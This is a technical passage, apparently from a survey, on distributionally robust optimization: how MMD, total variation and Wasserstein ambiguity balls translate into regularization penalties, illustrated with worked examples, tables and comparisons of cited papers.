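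Husain's shift can thus improve a finite bound only in spaces that contain constants, such as that of the polynomial kernel (1 + xx′)².

No shift helps with an unbounded loss. *Bulk-Calibrated Credal Ambiguity Sets* (2026) considers kernels for which k(x, x) never exceeds some number κ². Every RKHS function g then satisfies |g(x)| ≤ κ‖g‖, so the RKHS does not contain squared error on an unbounded data space, and the bound is infinite. The worst-case risk is infinite too. Replacing a share t of the mass with any other distribution changes the embedding by at most 2κt, so an adversary with radius ε can move a share ε/(2κ) to points where the loss is as large as desired. An MMD ball with such a kernel is therefore useful only if the loss or the data are bounded.

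### The norm of the loss and the norm of the model

Kernel methods such as ridge regression usually penalize the norm of the model f, whereas the MMD penalty applies to the norm of the loss, which can be very different. If the correct labels are given by a function t(x), the squared error is h = (f − t)². With a Gaussian kernel of width σ, the model f(x) = exp(−x²/(2σ²)) has norm 1. When t = 0, its squared error is exp(−x²/σ²), a Gaussian bump narrower by a factor of √2. Minh (2012), in *Further properties of Gaussian Reproducing Kernel Hilbert Spaces*, proved that a Gaussian bump belongs to the RKHS only if its width is more than 1/√2 times that of the kernel. The squared error has exactly this width, so it lies outside the RKHS and its norm is infinite.

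Staib and Jegelka therefore measure products with a narrower kernel. If ‖·‖_σ is the norm for the Gaussian kernel of width σ, their inequality is

‖fg‖_{σ/√2} ≤ ‖f‖_σ ‖g‖_σ.

The width changes from σ to σ/√2 because the product fg lies in the space of the squared kernel. The function f(x)g(x′) of two variables has norm ‖f‖_σ ‖g‖_σ in the space whose kernel is the product of two Gaussian kernels of width σ. Setting x′ = x turns that function into fg and the product kernel into the square of a Gaussian kernel, which is a Gaussian kernel of width σ/√2. This restriction can't increase the norm, so ‖fg‖_{σ/√2} ≤ ‖f‖_σ ‖g‖_σ.

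Their own proof uses matrices and gives more information. For a model f that is a finite sum of bumps, they construct a symmetric matrix whose eigenvalues λⱼ satisfy

‖f‖_σ² = Σ λⱼ² and ‖f²‖_{σ/√2}² = Σ λⱼ⁴.

The norm of f² is therefore at most the squared norm of f, and the two are equal only if at most one eigenvalue is nonzero, as when f is a single bump. For f = k(1, ·) − k(−1, ·) with σ = 1, the eigenvalues are 0.93 and −0.93, the squared norm of f is 1.73, and the norm of f² is 1.22.

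Expanding (f − t)² and applying the inequality to the cross term gives

‖(f − t)²‖_{σ/√2} ≤ ‖f²‖_{σ/√2} + 2‖f‖_σ ‖t‖_σ + ‖t²‖_{σ/√2}.

The ambiguity set must also be a ball for the narrower kernel. Staib and Jegelka use this bound mainly to recover a known generalization guarantee for kernel ridge regression. Because its right-hand side depends on both ‖f‖_σ and ‖f²‖_{σ/√2}, they also propose a new regularizer that penalizes both. With this regularizer, the best model need not be a sum of bumps centred on the sample points, the property that makes ordinary kernel ridge regression easy to solve. For models that do have this form, ‖f²‖_{σ/√2} and its gradient are easy to compute from the kernel matrix.

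Staib and Jegelka tested the idea on an artificial regression problem with σ = 1 and the target k(1, ·) − k(−1, ·). The population was 10,000 points from a standard normal distribution. The easy setting used 1,000 of them for training, with label noise of variance 0.01, and the hard setting used 100, with noise of variance 1. They fitted models with either λ‖f‖_σ² or λ‖f²‖_{σ/√2} as the penalty, over a range of strengths λ, and averaged the results over 100 resampled training sets in the easy setting and 1,000 in the hard one.

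With a well-chosen λ, the penalty on f² gave a lower population error in both settings. It also seemed less sensitive to λ, since the error rose only slowly when λ was too small. The test is narrow because the target is one-dimensional and belongs to the learner's RKHS. The test also omits the ‖f‖_σ term in the bound. Its training and test inputs have the same distribution, so it measures protection against overfitting, not against a distribution shift.

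### An adversary who can only reweight the sample

For a neural network, even an upper bound on ‖h‖ is hard to find. Staib and Jegelka instead search for the worst distribution only among those that put weights wᵢ on the n sample points. Let v be the vector of changes wᵢ − 1/n, and let K be the kernel matrix, whose entries are the similarities k(xᵢ, xⱼ). The MMD constraint becomes vᵀKv ≤ ε², so the adversary maximizes a linear function inside an ellipsoid, with non-negative weights that sum to 1.

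If ε is small enough that no weight reaches zero, the solution has a closed form. Let ℓ be the vector of sample losses and **1** the vector of ones, and assume that K is invertible. Then the restricted worst-case risk is

E_P[h] + ε √( ℓᵀK⁻¹ℓ − (ℓᵀK⁻¹**1**)² / (**1**ᵀK⁻¹**1**) ).

The square root is the smallest value of √((ℓ − b**1**)ᵀK⁻¹(ℓ − b**1**)) over all constants b, which is the RKHS norm of the loss on the sample after the best constant shift. On finitely many points with an invertible kernel matrix, every function has a finite norm, including constants. Husain's shift therefore lowers the penalty here, even for a Gaussian kernel, unless the best constant is zero.

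If K is the identity matrix, which a Gaussian kernel approaches as its width shrinks to zero, the penalty becomes

ε √n × (standard deviation of the sample losses).

For the earlier sample with losses 0, 0, 1 and 3, the standard deviation is 1.22, so a radius of 0.2 gives a penalty of 0.49. The worst-case weights are 0.17, 0.17, 0.25 and 0.41. This ball is also a chi-squared ball, since the chi-squared divergence here is n times the squared MMD. The weights on the two zero-loss points reach zero at ε = 0.61. Beyond that radius, the formula implies negative weights, so a learner can lower the objective by making a good prediction slightly worse.

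If the kernel's bumps overlap, the penalty also depends on where the losses occur. If the sample has two points whose losses differ by 1, the standard deviation of the losses is 0.5 wherever the points lie. With a Gaussian kernel of width 1, however, the restricted penalty is 0.71ε if the points are far apart, 1.13ε if they are 1 apart and 10ε if they are 0.1 apart. Moving mass between similar points uses little of the radius, so a loss that changes sharply between them gets a large penalty.

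The full MMD ball contains every distribution this adversary can choose, so the restricted value is a lower bound on the worst-case risk. Staib and Jegelka conclude that, for a suitable kernel, MMD DRO regularizes at least as strongly as the standard deviation. Their kernel treats all distinct points as completely unrelated, which makes the full ball far more permissive than the restricted one. On a continuous data space, an adversary using the full ball can spread a share ε√n of the mass over a small region where the loss is highest. With n = 100 sample points and a radius of ε = 0.1, this share is all of the mass. The restricted version avoids such extremes but, like a chi-squared ball, excludes any continuous true distribution.

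### The exact worst case

Kernel DRO, the method of Zhu and colleagues, searches for the cheapest function above the loss, so h itself need not lie in the RKHS. For an MMD ball, the problem is to

minimize over b and f: b + E_P[f] + ε‖f‖, subject to b + f(x) ≥ h(x) for every x in the data space,

where b is a constant and f belongs to the RKHS. Because b does not enter the norm, it makes no difference whether the RKHS contains constants.

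The improvement can be large. Suppose the data space is the interval from −2 to 2, the only sample point is 0, and the loss is max(|x| − 1, 0). The loss is flat between −1 and 1, so its penalty with a Gaussian kernel is infinite after any shift. Let the kernel have width 1. The best function above the loss is then

0.70 + 0.41 k(−2, x) + 0.41 k(2, x) − 0.81 k(0, x).

The bounding function equals the loss at −2, 0 and 2 and exceeds it everywhere else. Its value at the sample point is 0 and its RKHS part has norm 0.90, so the worst-case risk is at most 0.90ε. The adversary reaches this bound by moving equal mass from 0 to −2 and 2. At ε = 0.5, 45 per cent of the mass moves and the expected loss is 0.45. The bound remains exact until all the mass has moved, at ε = 1.11.

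The same method handles sets that are not balls. If we use the kernel (1 + x·x′)² and require Q to have the same embedding as P, Q can be any distribution with the same means, variances and covariances as P. This gives an ambiguity set like Scarf's. Zhu and colleagues note that a Gaussian-kernel ball of radius 2 contains every distribution, so the problem becomes ordinary robust optimization. A radius of √2 is enough, because a Gaussian kernel is never negative.

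The constraint is hard to enforce computationally because it must hold at infinitely many points. Zhu and colleagues give two methods. One imposes the constraint only at a finite set of candidate points, which can include points outside the sample. If the loss is convex in the model's parameters, the result is a convex program that standard software can solve. This method is equivalent to restricting the adversary to distributions on the candidate points, so it can underestimate the worst-case risk.

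The other method, stochastic functional gradient DRO, is designed for larger problems and for models such as neural networks. It replaces the infinitely many constraints with the single condition that the average violation, max(h(x) − b − f(x), 0), is zero when x is drawn from a sampling distribution that covers the whole data space. It approximates f by a weighted sum of random cosine waves. Each step draws a batch of training data and a batch of candidate points, estimates the gradients, and updates the model, b and f together. For a continuous loss, zero average violation is equivalent to the original constraint, but a violation in a small part of a high-dimensional space may add almost nothing to the estimated average. The computed value is then not a guaranteed upper bound.

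Zhu and colleagues ran two main experiments, which they describe as demonstrations rather than benchmarks. In the first, the learner solved a ten-dimensional least-squares problem that depended on one uncertain number. The ten training values came from the interval between −0.5 and 0.5, and the test values came from intervals up to five times as wide. Ordinary training got worse quickly as the test interval widened. Classical robust optimization performed best under large shifts but was conservative under small ones, and Kernel DRO fell between these two methods.

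In the second experiment, a two-layer neural network classified images of handwritten zeros and ones. It was tested on clean images and on images that an algorithm had perturbed to cause errors. Ordinary training did well on clean images and poorly on perturbed ones. Training directly on perturbed images gave the most robust network under large perturbations, but the worst results on clean images. Kernel DRO, with a radius of 0.5, was more robust than ordinary training and lost little accuracy on clean images. Its data space consisted of training images with each pixel changed by at most 0.5, so the adversary could not use arbitrary images. The experiment does not separate the effect of this restriction from that of the MMD ball.

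### Methods from 2025 and 2026

The recent paper *Decision Making under Model Misspecification* centres the MMD ball on a prediction from a fitted statistical model instead of on the sample. The prediction comes from a Bayesian method that also uses MMD, which limits the influence of outliers. The paper still solves the problem with the Kernel DRO dual.

One example uses a normal model and data with 20 per cent outliers. The standard Bayesian prediction has a Kullback–Leibler divergence of 0.38 from the true distribution, but only 0.18 from a wrong one whose mean is too high. Any ball around this prediction large enough to contain the true distribution therefore also contains the wrong one. The robust prediction has an MMD of 0.55 from the true distribution and 0.65 from the wrong one, so a ball of radius 0.6 around it contains only the true one. On newsvendor and portfolio problems with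 misspecified models, the method gave better results on new data than other Bayesian and sample-based forms of DRO.

*Robust Out-of-Distribution Stochastic Optimization* (2026) learns both the centre and the radius of an RKHS ball from data. The learned ball alone gives too little robustness, so the method enlarges it by a chosen margin and minimizes the worst-case loss over the distributions whose embeddings lie in the enlarged ball.

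Researchers still usually simplify the computation by working with finitely many points. *Robust MCVaR Portfolio Optimization with Ellipsoidal Support* (2025) estimates the MMD from samples and reduces a portfolio problem to a linear objective with quadratic constraints. The quadratic constraint comes from the kernel matrix, as it does in Staib and Jegelka's restricted problem.

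## What penalty does a total variation ball give?

A total variation adversary may move a share r of the probability mass to any points in the data space, near or far. The penalty therefore depends only on the values of the loss, not on a kernel or on how steeply the loss changes.

With total variation on the scale from 0 to 1, the test functions lie between −1/2 and 1/2. To contain h − b, we must stretch this class by twice the largest absolute value of h − b. That value is smallest when b lies halfway between the infimum and the supremum of h, where it equals half the range. The stretch is then the full range, and the simple bound becomes

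worst-case risk ≤ E_P[h] + r (sup h − inf h).

We can also see this directly, because any mass that moves starts at a loss of at least inf h and ends at a loss of at most sup h.

The supremum and infimum run over the whole data space, including points outside the sample. But the adversary can only remove mass that the reference distribution has, so we may replace inf h by the lowest loss in the sample. The bound remains valid and may become smaller.

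### Where the factor of two goes

On the doubled scale, moving a share r of the mass gives a distance of 2r, and the penalty is this distance times half the range, which is still r times the range. Husain uses the doubled scale, as do Gotoh, Kim and Lim in *Robustness Measures in Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2025) and Shida and Ito in *Explicit Reformulation of Discrete Distributionally Robust Optimization Problems* (2025). Dixit, Ahmadi and Burdick use the scale from 0 to 1 in *Distributionally Robust Model Predictive Control with Total Variation Distance* (2022), as does Farokhi in *Distributionally-Robust Optimization with Noisy Data for Discrete Uncertainties Using Total Variation Distance* (2023).

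The factor of two is easy to get wrong. Gotoh and colleagues derive a multiplier of half the range, but an overview earlier in their paper gives the full range. Dixit and colleagues remark that the probability of an event can change by at most 2α when the radius is α, but on their scale the limit is α, as they give it in their lemma.

Farokhi's paper has a factor of two for another reason. If |h| never exceeds L, Farokhi bounds the excess by 2L times the distance. For a loss between 0 and L, subtracting L/2 from the loss first would halve this bound. The larger bound is enough for Farokhi's purpose, which is only to prove that the excess vanishes as the ball shrinks.

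### The exact worst case

The adversary maximizes the expected loss by moving the share r of the mass with the lowest losses to where the loss is highest. Moving a unit of mass raises the expected loss by at most sup h minus the loss at its original location, and this difference is largest where the original loss is lowest. If no point attains the supremum, the adversary can get arbitrarily close to it.

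The mass left in place is the worst 1 − r share of the original losses. Its mean is the **conditional value-at-risk** (CVaR), a standard measure of risk in finance. Hence

worst-case risk = r sup h + (1 − r) CVaR₁₋ᵣ(h).

Kuhn and colleagues prove this formula for a compact data space and an upper semicontinuous loss. These conditions ensure that a worst distribution exists, but the formula for the worst-case value holds without them. In their proof, the adversary moves the mass with the lowest losses, although they describe it beforehand as moving the mass with high losses. At r = 0.1, that description would have the adversary move 90 per cent of the mass, far more than the ball allows.

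The search for the cheapest function above the loss leads to the same formula. Suppose that g may not fall below some level τ. The lowest such function above h is max(h, τ), and its range is sup h − τ. Minimizing over the level gives

worst-case risk = inf over τ of { E_P[max(h, τ)] + r (sup h − τ) }.

At τ = inf h, this is the range penalty. Raising τ slightly from there lowers the second term by r times the increase. It raises the first term by the increase times the share of mass at the lowest loss, plus a negligible amount from losses just above it. If that share is below r, the bound improves. So **the penalty is tight exactly when at least a share r of the mass already has the lowest possible loss.**

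A hinge loss can satisfy this condition, since it is zero for every point the model classifies with enough margin. When the labels are continuous, squared error usually cannot, because hardly any prediction is exactly right.

Suppose a sample of five points has losses 0, 1, 1, 2 and 6, and every point in the data space has a loss between 0 and 6. The average training loss is 2 and the range of the loss is 6.

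| Radius r | Mean of the worst 1 − r share | Worst-case risk | Training loss plus penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.22 | 2.6 | 2.6 |
| 0.2 | 2.50 | 3.2 | 3.2 |
| 0.3 | 2.71 | 3.7 | 3.8 |
| 0.6 | 4.00 | 5.2 | 5.6 |
| 0.8 | 6.00 | 6.0 | 6.8 |

Up to r = 0.2, the adversary moves mass only from the point with loss 0, and each unit moved raises the expected loss by 6. It then has to take mass from the points with loss 1, where each unit adds 5, and after r = 0.6 from the point with loss 2, where each unit adds 4. At r = 0.8, all the mass is at the worst point.

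Gotoh and colleagues state the range formula for when twice the radius is less than the smallest point mass, which here means r below 0.1. The formula still holds up to r = 0.2, because the adversary can move all of the mass away from the point with the lowest loss.

At r = 0.3, the worst 70 per cent of the sample includes only half of one of the points with loss 1, so that point gets half weight in the mean. Shida and Ito define CVaR as the average of all losses at or above a threshold, which would give 2.5 instead of 2.71. They allow for the difference by working with a value between this average and the average of the losses strictly above the threshold. Kuhn and colleagues would call 2.71 the 0.7-CVaR, while Gotoh and colleagues would call it the 0.3-CVaR.

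### Effects on the trained model

Two models with the same training losses and the same highest loss have the same worst-case risk over a total variation ball, even if one model's loss varies smoothly and the other's jumps between neighbouring inputs. The ball therefore gives the learner no reason to prefer the smooth model. A total variation ball also doesn't need a distance between inputs, which can be an advantage for categorical data. Farokhi points out that a Wasserstein ball requires a distance between categories such as male and female, and that any choice of distance may be artificial.

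A learner who minimizes the exact worst case ignores the fraction r of the sample with the lowest loss and gives extra weight r to the point in the data space with the highest loss. That point may be an input that never occurs in practice, or a clear image with the wrong label.

With the range penalty, a learner can also lower the bound by making a good prediction worse. In the example with r = 0.3, suppose the lowest loss rises from 0 to 0.5 and the other losses stay the same. The training loss rises by 0.1 but the penalty falls by 0.15, so the bound drops from 3.8 to 3.75, even though the exact worst case stays at 3.7. For a non-negative loss, we can avoid this problem by replacing the infimum with 0, which gives the bound E_P[h] + r sup h.

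For an unbounded loss, the penalty and the worst-case risk are infinite at every positive radius. Cross-entropy, the usual loss for training classifiers, is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to the correct label. If the model's scores are unrestricted, this probability can be arbitrarily close to zero, so an adversary with any radius r > 0 can make the expected loss arbitrarily large. If the model never assigns a probability below 0.01, the loss cannot exceed 4.6, and a radius of 0.05 adds at most 0.23.

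Bounded inputs can make the penalty finite too, and for logistic regression it then has a familiar form. The logistic loss at margin m is log(1 + e⁻ᵐ). Suppose the inputs fill a ball of radius R around the origin and either label can occur with any input. The margins of a linear model with weights w then run from −M to M, where M = R‖w‖∗, and the range of the loss is

log(1 + eᴹ) − log(1 + e⁻ᴹ) = M.

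The penalty is therefore rR‖w‖∗, where r is the share of mass that moves and R is the radius of the whole input space. A Wasserstein ball also gives a multiple of ‖w‖∗, but its multiplier is the distance the adversary may move the mass.

### Why it does not regularize 0–1 loss

The 0–1 loss is 1 for a wrong prediction and 0 for a correct one. If either label can occur with any input, every classifier has loss 0 at some data points and 1 at others. The range of the loss is therefore 1 for every classifier, so the penalty is the constant r.

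The exact worst case does not distinguish between classifiers any better. If a model's training error is e, the adversary moves mass from correct predictions to wrong ones, and the worst-case error is

min(e + r, 1).

With r = 0.1, training errors of 5 and 8 per cent become worst-case errors of 15 and 18 per cent, so the ranking is unchanged. The worst-case error equals e + r until that sum reaches 1. It then stays at 1, and models with different training errors tie. At r = 0.95, for instance, both models have a worst-case error of 1.

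*Does Distributionally Robust Supervised Learning Give Robust Classifiers?* (Hu, Niu et al., 2016) proves a similar result for f-divergence balls in which the adversary can only reweight the data. With 0–1 loss, the worst-case error is the most total weight the adversary can put on the model's errors, which depends on the model only through its ordinary error. The worst-case error therefore rises with the ordinary error until it reaches 1. Choosing the strength of a regularizer, for example, by worst-case 0–1 error will select the setting with the lowest ordinary error.

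We usually train classifiers with a surrogate such as cross-entropy, and a robust surrogate objective can select a different model, but Hu and colleagues show that this often helps less than expected. If φ is differentiable, which excludes total variation, and the learner may choose any function, then robust training with common surrogates has a solution that makes the same predictions as the best classifier for the training distribution. For more limited models that output a single score, every stationary point of robust training is also a stationary point of ordinary training with some steeper loss. A steeper loss gives outliers more influence, but it does not in general make the 0–1 error more robust to a change in distribution. They attribute this to both the 0–1 loss and the adversary's excessive freedom, and propose allowing only shifts with a known structure.

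Outside classification, the range of a 0–1 loss can depend on the decision. Dixit and colleagues plan a robot's movements under random disturbances that take finitely many values. The loss is 1 if the robot leaves its permitted region and 0 otherwise, and the worst-case probability of leaving must stay below a limit. They replace this with a simpler requirement, that the ordinary probability of leaving plus the radius must not exceed the limit. They note that no plan can meet the simpler requirement when the radius is larger than the limit. But a plan that keeps the robot inside under every possible disturbance always has loss 0, so its worst-case probability of leaving is 0 and it meets the original requirement at any radius.

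### Keeping the adversary inside the sample

According to Kuhn and colleagues, most of the literature uses a restricted total variation ball, whose distributions put no mass where the reference distribution has none. For a finite sample, the supremum in the exact formula then becomes the largest loss in the sample. Suppose the data space in the example also contains an unseen point with loss 10. At r = 0.1, an unrestricted adversary raises the expected loss from 2 to 3, while a restricted one raises it to 2.6.

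The restriction keeps the worst-case cross-entropy finite whenever the sample losses are finite, and we can compute it by sorting those losses. But it removes any protection against new points. If a model has the same loss at every sample point, the penalty is zero at any radius, however badly the model does elsewhere.

Other limits on the reweighting lead to other penalties. Gotoh and colleagues compare ambiguity sets by how fast the worst-case expected loss rises as the set starts to grow. They interpret this rate as a measure of how fragile a decision is. The table applies several of their results to the five losses above.

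| What the adversary may do to the sample weights | Initial rise in expected loss | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Move a share r of the mass | r × (largest loss − smallest loss) | 6r |
| Take a share r equally from all the mass and put it anywhere in the sample | r × (largest loss − mean) | 4r |
| Multiply any weight by up to 1 + d | d × (mean − smallest loss) | 2d |
| Change the weights by a root-mean-square proportion of up to d | d × standard deviation | 2.1d |

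The second row is a version of Huber's contamination model. Contamination replaces points regardless of their loss, whereas the total variation adversary removes those with the lowest loss. Gotoh and colleagues warn that a decision that is robust by one of these measures can be more fragile than the ordinary solution by another. They recommend choosing the set based on which part of the loss distribution one wants to control.

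Shida and Ito turn each of the problems for the sets in the last two rows into a single smooth minimization, which is convex if the loss is convex in the decision. They use these sets instead of total variation because the absolute value in the definition of total variation is not differentiable. If an adversary may multiply weights by up to 1 + d, the worst case is the mean of the worst 1/(1 + d) share of the losses. With r = d/(1 + d), this is the CVaR term in the total variation formula. Both adversaries remove a share r of the mass from the lowest losses, but this one has to spread it over the remaining points in proportion to their weights. At r = 0.2, the five losses give a worst case of 2.5, compared with 3.2 for total variation.

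The method was tested on designing a patrol robot's movements, where the cost was the average time the robot took to reach a location. Depending on the size of the ambiguity set, the mean cost varied by up to 3 per cent and its standard deviation by up to 14 per cent. The CVaR fell by up to 13 per cent.

The total variation problem can also become a single minimization, although not a smooth one. We minimize

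r m + (1 − r) τ + average of max(h − τ, 0)

over the model, τ and a number m that must be at least as large as every loss. Dixit and colleagues use this form for the quadratic costs in their robot problem and obtain a quadratic program, which standard software solves efficiently.

Farokhi derives a linear program for the worst case when the data contain noise with a known distribution. The ambiguity set contains every distribution that lies within the radius of the noisy sample once the noise is added. In an experiment with about 2.26 million loans, Farokhi predicted interest rates from credit ratings and loan sizes, after grouping all three into a few levels and adding noise to protect privacy. With heavy noise, the robust regression overtook ordinary regression on the noisy data as the sample grew, and with moderate noise it was better at every sample size. With little noise, ordinary regression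 was almost as good as regression on the clean data. The experiment did not include a method that corrects for the noise without optimizing for the worst case, so the gains may come from the correction instead of the total variation ball.

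## How do the three penalties compare on the same function?

Let the data be numbers between 0 and 1, P the uniform distribution on that interval, and h(x) = x², so the training loss is 1/3. For the MMD ball we use the kernel k(x, y) = 1 + min(x, y), because x² has infinite norm under a Gaussian kernel.

*Very Low Truncation Dimension for High Dimensional Integration Under Modest Error Demand* (2015) describes the RKHS of min(x, y). It contains functions that vanish at 0, and the norm of such a function is the root mean square of its slope over the interval. Adding 1 to the kernel brings in the constants, which cost nothing after the best shift. The MMD penalty is therefore the root-mean-square slope of the loss. Since x² has slope 2x, the three penalties per unit of radius are

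- largest slope, for Wasserstein: 2
- root-mean-square slope, for MMD: 2/√3 ≈ 1.155
- total rise, for total variation: 1.

### Three adversaries with the same target

Let F_P(x) be the share of P's mass at or below x, and define F_Q the same way. The gap G(x) = F_P(x) − F_Q(x) is then the net share of mass that the adversary carries from the left of x to the right of it. Mass that crosses a short stretch dx raises its loss by h′(x) dx, so

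E_Q[h] − E_P[h] = ∫ h′(x) G(x) dx.

Each distance limits the size of G differently. On the line, the 1-Wasserstein distance is the area under |G|, a formula that *Hilbert space embeddings and metrics on probability measures* (2009) quotes. The MMD with this kernel is the root mean square of G, as *Random Field Representations of Kernel Distances* (2025) derives. Under total variation with radius r, |G| is at most r, because at most a share r of the probability can move across any point.

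The Wasserstein adversary looks for the largest gain per unit of distance. Moving mass from x to 1 gains 1 − x² over a distance of 1 − x, which is 1 + x per unit, so the best mass to move is the mass already closest to 1. The adversary collects everything in a strip of width s below 1 and piles it up at 1. The average distance moved is s²/2, so s = √(2ε), and the excess over the training loss is

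2ε − (2ε)^(3/2)/3.

At ε = 0.02, the top fifth of the data moves to 1 and the excess is 0.0373, while the penalty is 0.04. The penalty is larger because it applies the slope of 2 to every move, and h reaches that slope only at the endpoint. The excess falls short of the penalty by a fraction √(2ε)/3, which shrinks with the radius but is never zero.

For the MMD adversary, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality shows that, with the root mean square of G fixed, ∫ h′G is largest when G is proportional to h′, so G(x) = cx for some c. Then F_Q(x) = (1 − c)x below 1, with a jump of c at 1, so Q is a mixture of P, with weight 1 − c, and a point mass at 1, with weight c. Its MMD from P is c/√3, so c = √3 ε. The excess is then 2ε/√3, which exactly equals the penalty until ε = 1/√3 ≈ 0.577, where c = 1 and Q puts all its mass at 1.

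The total variation adversary moves the mass between 0 and r, where the losses are lowest, to 1. The excess is r − r³/3. The penalty, r, is slightly too high because only the point 0 has a loss of 0, and P puts no mass there. At r = 0.02 the difference is less than three millionths.

All three move probability mass to the same place but take it from different places. The next table lists all three distances for each resulting distribution, with each shift sized to raise the expected loss by 0.0373.

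| Worst distribution for | What moves to 1 | Wasserstein | MMD | Total variation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wasserstein | everything above 0.8 | 0.020 | 0.052 | 0.200 |
| MMD | 5.6% of the mass, taken evenly | 0.028 | 0.032 | 0.056 |
| Total variation | the lowest 3.7% of the mass | 0.037 | 0.037 | 0.037 |

In each distance column, the adversary designed for that distance has the smallest value. The first distribution is a small shift in Wasserstein distance but a large one in total variation, because it moves a fifth of the data.

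### A sample of five points

If P instead consists of five equal atoms at 0, 1/4, 1/2, 3/4 and 1, and the adversary can still use the whole interval, the training loss becomes 0.375. The penalties stay the same because they depend only on h, but the worst cases change.

No mass is left just below 1, so the Wasserstein adversary does best by moving the atom at 3/4 to 1, which gains 1.75 per unit of distance. At ε = 0.05, the whole atom moves and the excess is 0.2 × 7/16 = 0.0875, while the penalty is 0.1. The penalty stays a seventh too high however small the radius is, whereas with uniform P it became more accurate as the radius shrank.

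The total variation penalty is now tight for r up to 0.2. A fifth of the mass has the lowest possible loss, so moving a share r of the total mass from 0 to 1 raises the expected loss by exactly r.

The MMD penalty is no longer tight at any positive radius. Equality in the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality would still need G(x) = cx, which means F_Q(x) = F_P(x) − cx. But F_P is now a step function, flat between atoms, so F_Q would decrease between them, which a cumulative distribution function cannot do. The adversary would have to remove some mass from every part of the interval, and the sample has no mass between its atoms.

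The penalty is not quite tight here. G cannot rise between atoms, so the best choice is to hold it constant over each step at the average of cx. For radii up to about 0.46, this gives an excess of (√21/4)ε ≈ 1.146ε, slightly below the penalty of 1.155ε. The adversary moves mass c/8 from the atom at 0 and c/4 from each of the three middle atoms to x = 1.

We can check both the Wasserstein and the MMD figures with the function above the loss that has the smallest penalized sample average. This function, g, joins the points of the curve x² at the five atoms with straight lines. It lies on or above x² because x² is convex, and it has the same sample average because the two agree at every atom. Its slopes are 0.25, 0.75, 1.25 and 1.75, so its largest slope is 1.75 and its root-mean-square slope is √21/4, matching the Wasserstein and MMD rates just found. Its total rise is still 1. With 101 evenly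 spaced atoms instead of five, the same calculation shows that the MMD penalty is only about 0.001% too high at small radii.

At a radius of 0.05, the figures are as follows.

| Distance | Penalty | Exact excess, uniform P | Exact excess, five atoms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1-Wasserstein | 0.10000 | 0.08946 | 0.08750 |
| MMD | 0.05774 | 0.05774 | 0.05728 |
| Total variation | 0.05000 | 0.04996 | 0.05000 |

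For the same loss, only the MMD penalty is tight under the uniform distribution, and only the total variation penalty is tight under the five atoms. Tightness depends on h and P together, so it would be a mistake to rank the three distances by it. In this example, the gap that matters in practice is the Wasserstein one, which is 12 to 14 per cent of the exact excess.

For uniform P, the approximate penalty of an order-2 Wasserstein ball is, like the MMD penalty, ε times the root-mean-square slope, or 1.155ε. This match depends on P being uniform, because the Wasserstein penalty averages the squared slope over P, whereas the MMD penalty with this kernel averages it over the interval whatever P is. With the five atoms, the order-2 Wasserstein penalty becomes 1.225ε and the MMD penalty stays the same. More broadly, Staib and Jegelka point out that their norm generally penalizes the loss itself,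 while the Wasserstein result penalizes only its gradient.

### Which norm controls which

On x², the total variation penalty is 1, the MMD penalty is 1.155 and the Wasserstein penalty is 2. The order is the same for every loss on this interval with this kernel. Because the interval has length 1, the total rise cannot exceed the root-mean-square slope, which in turn cannot exceed the largest slope. With the most commonly used kernels, the MMD penalty becomes the largest of the three.

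The reason is a short inequality. By the reproducing property and Cauchy–Schwarz,

|h(x) − h(y)| ≤ ‖h‖ · ‖k(x, ·) − k(y, ·)‖.

The last factor is the kernel distance, which is the distance between the two bumps. Fiedler (2023) notes in *Lipschitz and Hölder continuity in Reproducing Kernel Hilbert Spaces* that if we measure steps in the input by the kernel distance, a function's RKHS norm is always a Lipschitz constant for it, and this gives two bounds.

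- If k(x, x) never exceeds κ², no two bumps are more than 2κ apart, so the range of h is at most 2κ‖h‖.
- If the kernel distance is at most L times the ordinary distance (the map from points to bumps is then Lipschitz), the Lipschitz constant of h is at most L‖h‖.

A Gaussian kernel of width σ satisfies both conditions, with L = 1/σ, and its bumps are never more than √2 apart in the kernel's norm. A single bump of width 1 has norm 1, so its slope can be at most 1 and its range at most 1.41. Its steepest slope is 0.61, and its range is below 1. Cranko and colleagues warn that the norm may bound the slope only loosely and prefer to constrain the slope separately.

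The corresponding inequalities between the distances run in the opposite direction. MMD is at most L times the 1-Wasserstein distance and at most 2κr. *Hilbert space embeddings and metrics on probability measures* proves both bounds, stating the first with transport cost measured by the kernel distance. An MMD ball of radius Lε therefore contains the Wasserstein ball of radius ε, so its penalty is at least as large.

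A small slope and range do not guarantee a finite RKHS norm. On [0, 1], the function x² has a slope of at most 2 and a range of 1, but its norm is infinite under the Gaussian kernel, the most popular kernel. Every function in the Gaussian RKHS extends to the whole line as a bounded, analytic function, and the only analytic extension of x² is x² itself, which is unbounded. Subtracting a constant from x² leaves the norm infinite. The simple MMD bound for this loss is therefore infinite at every positive radius, although the worst-case risk cannot exceed 1.

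A function's Lipschitz constant, its steepest slope, limits its range, which on a data space of diameter D is at most D times that constant. A small range does not limit the slope, however. For example, 0.01 sin(1000x) has a range of only 0.02 but a Lipschitz constant of 10.

The example's kernel fails the second condition above. The kernel distance between x and y is √|x − y|, which is far larger than |x − y| when the points are close. The function x^0.6 is infinitely steep at 0, yet its root-mean-square slope is only 1.34. Fiedler shows that this is typical. A Lipschitz kernel guarantees only that functions in its RKHS change by at most a multiple of the square root of the distance between points. Anyone who wants an RKHS penalty to limit the slope therefore has to check the map from points to bumps, not just whether the kernel is Lipschitz.

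### Why a radius of 0.1 means three different things

A Wasserstein radius has the units of the data. If we record x as a percentage instead of a fraction, a radius of 0.02 becomes 2, the largest slope falls from 2 to 0.02, and the penalty is unchanged. An MMD radius depends on the scale of the kernel, since multiplying the kernel by 4 doubles every MMD and halves every function's norm. A total variation radius is a share of the probability mass and has no units. Only the full penalty, including the radius, has the same meaning under all three, because it is an amount of loss.

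Even with the units fixed, the radius at which a ball contains every distribution on [0, 1] differs among the three distances. In the example, for a ball around the uniform distribution, this radius is 0.5 for Wasserstein, 0.577 for MMD and 1 for total variation. The uniform distribution is 0.075 from the five atoms in Wasserstein distance and 0.091 in MMD, so Wasserstein and MMD balls of radius 0.1 around the atoms both contain it. A total variation ball around the atoms needs the maximum radius of 1 to contain it or any other continuous distribution. The comparison also changes with dimension. *Embedding large subsets of Wasserstein spaces into Banach spaces* (2026) notes that a random sample of n points from a uniform distribution in d dimensions lies about n^(−1/d) from it in Wasserstein distance but about n^(−1/2) in MMD.

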